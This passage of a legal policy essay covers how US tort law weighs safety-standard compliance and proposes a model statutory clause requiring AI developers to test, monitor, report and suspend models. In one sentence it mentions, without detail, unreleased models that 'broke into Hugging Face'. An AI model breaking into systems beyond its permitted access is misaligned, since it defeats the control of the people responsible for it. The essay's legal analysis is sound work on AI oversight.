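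Following a rule protects a defendant less than many companies hope. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) surveyed reported American cases involving technologies from cars to medical devices and found that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive and that a violation is rarely enough by itself. A statute normally sets a minimum, and a reasonable person sometimes has to do more. Their sample was fairly small, but the same pattern recurred across very different industries.

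Legislatures can protect companies that comply with a safety standard from liability, if they do so clearly. In Texas, a manufacturer that followed a mandatory federal safety standard is presumed not liable, though the plaintiffs in *Toyota v. Reavis* (2021) overcame that presumption. Federal law can also block state claims altogether. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a federal rule had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices, so the Supreme Court did not allow a claim that a car should have had an airbag. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), however, the Court let a patient sue over a drug's warning label even though the FDA had approved it. A federal AI law should therefore state whether injured people can still sue, or courts will spend years working it out.

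Technical standards written by private or advisory bodies are further from being law, but they often reach the jury. Those for AI include NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Hurwitz and Lu found that judges mostly treat disputes about such documents as questions of evidence. The main points are these:

- **What the standard is for.** A standard may help to show that a precaution was practical, or that the industry knew of a danger, without fixing the level of care.
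- **Whom and what it covers.** A workplace rule written for employers may not be a fair test of a manufacturer, and a standard for an organisation's paperwork reveals little about whether a particular chatbot was safe.
- **When it appeared.** A standard published after the injury may show that a safer design was possible, but not what people expected of the developer at the time.
- **How the expert uses it.** Courts have excluded experts who named a standard but never applied it to the facts, and have admitted others who used none.

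Judges also disagree about whether a manufacturer can use its compliance as evidence in a strict liability case about a product's design. Some exclude it because these cases are about whether the product was safe, not whether its maker was careful.

*Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), an early test, arose from a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. Tesla wanted to show the jury an engineering standard that classifies such systems as needing a driver's constant supervision. The judge allowed it, but the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

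Hurwitz and Lu doubt that the first AI standards will carry much weight. An old industry custom deserves some respect because it reflects lessons from many accidents, while the AI standards were written before most of the accidents have happened. A developer's own written policy may matter more. In *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca* (2006), a Massachusetts company's truck with no working back-up alarm reversed over a police officer and killed him. No statute required an alarm, but the company's safety policy did, and the state's highest court accepted the violation of that policy as evidence of negligence. A framework published under SB 53 could be used in the same way if the developer had promised a precaution in it that would have prevented the injury. This is fair to the victim, but it gives developers another reason to promise little, so the law has to specify what they must promise.

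### A model clause

The following clause combines parts of these laws with the five tests for a monitoring promise. It would apply to developers above a size the legislature chooses.

> **Duty to test, monitor and adjust**
>
> (1) Before releasing a model, or using it in a way that could injure outsiders, a developer must adopt a written plan for each serious danger that it knows of or would discover by reasonable investigation. For each danger, the plan must state what the developer will measure, the trigger, the corrective step, the time allowed for it, and the officer responsible.
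>
> (2) A reviewer chosen by the regulator must first confirm that the plan is likely to detect each danger and limit the harm in time.
>
> (3) When a measurement reaches its trigger, the developer must complete the corrective step within the time allowed. The responsible officer may suspend the model without anyone's permission.
>
> (4) The developer must add a newly discovered danger to the plan within 14 days and take any urgent precaution at once. It may relax the plan only if new evidence supports the change and the reviewer agrees first.
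>
> (5) The developer must keep its test results, measurements, serious complaints, model versions and reasons for ten years. It must report to the regulator within 72 hours any trigger reached and any death or serious injury to which the model may have contributed.
>
> (6) If a breach of this section contributes to an injury of a kind that the plan had to address, a court must presume that the developer failed to take reasonable care, unless the developer proves otherwise. Compliance is evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defence.

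Part (1) turns a general promise into one an official can check. For the invented chatbot, the plan might require the company to restore the previous version within 24 hours if clinicians confirm seven harmful replies in its weekly sample. The words "would discover by reasonable investigation" are deliberately open. They preserve the duty in *Borel* to look for dangers, so a developer cannot shorten its plan by avoiding research. Part (1) also covers unreleased models like the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

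Under part (2), the developer still writes the plan, since it knows the model best, but it cannot approve the plan or choose the reviewer. The reviewer must consider whether the plan would work in time, which is harder than checking that the document is complete. A developer that intends to publish its model's weights would have to satisfy the reviewer with precautions other than withdrawal.

Part (3) requires action, whereas the delta smelt plan required only a meeting. The time allowed should depend on how quickly harm accumulates. If the hypothetical chatbot's harmful replies triple from six a week to 18, each day of delay allows nearly two additional harmful replies. For an agent that can delete files, the corrective step has to be automatic.

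Part (4) allows the standard to reflect new knowledge without a new statute. It treats relaxing a limit differently from tightening one because a developer under pressure to launch has an obvious motive to relax limits and seldom has a bad motive to tighten them. The 14 days are for writing a proper measurement and trigger. A developer that learned its chatbot was encouraging suicides would still have to act that day.

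The records in part (5) are the ones a plaintiff's expert needs, and a court can compare them with the plan. To protect privacy, the list excludes users' conversations, except for what serious complaints contain. The 72-hour limit comes from New York, but here one serious injury is enough to require a report.

The presumption in part (6) is milder than the rule in *Martin v. Herzog*. A developer could rebut it by showing a good reason for departing from its plan, as the walkers in *Tedla* had for breaking the traffic rule, and the family would still have to prove that the breach contributed to the death. A developer that followed a good plan would have strong evidence in its favour, but it could still lose if a cheap precaution outside the plan would have saved the user and a reasonable developer would have taken it.
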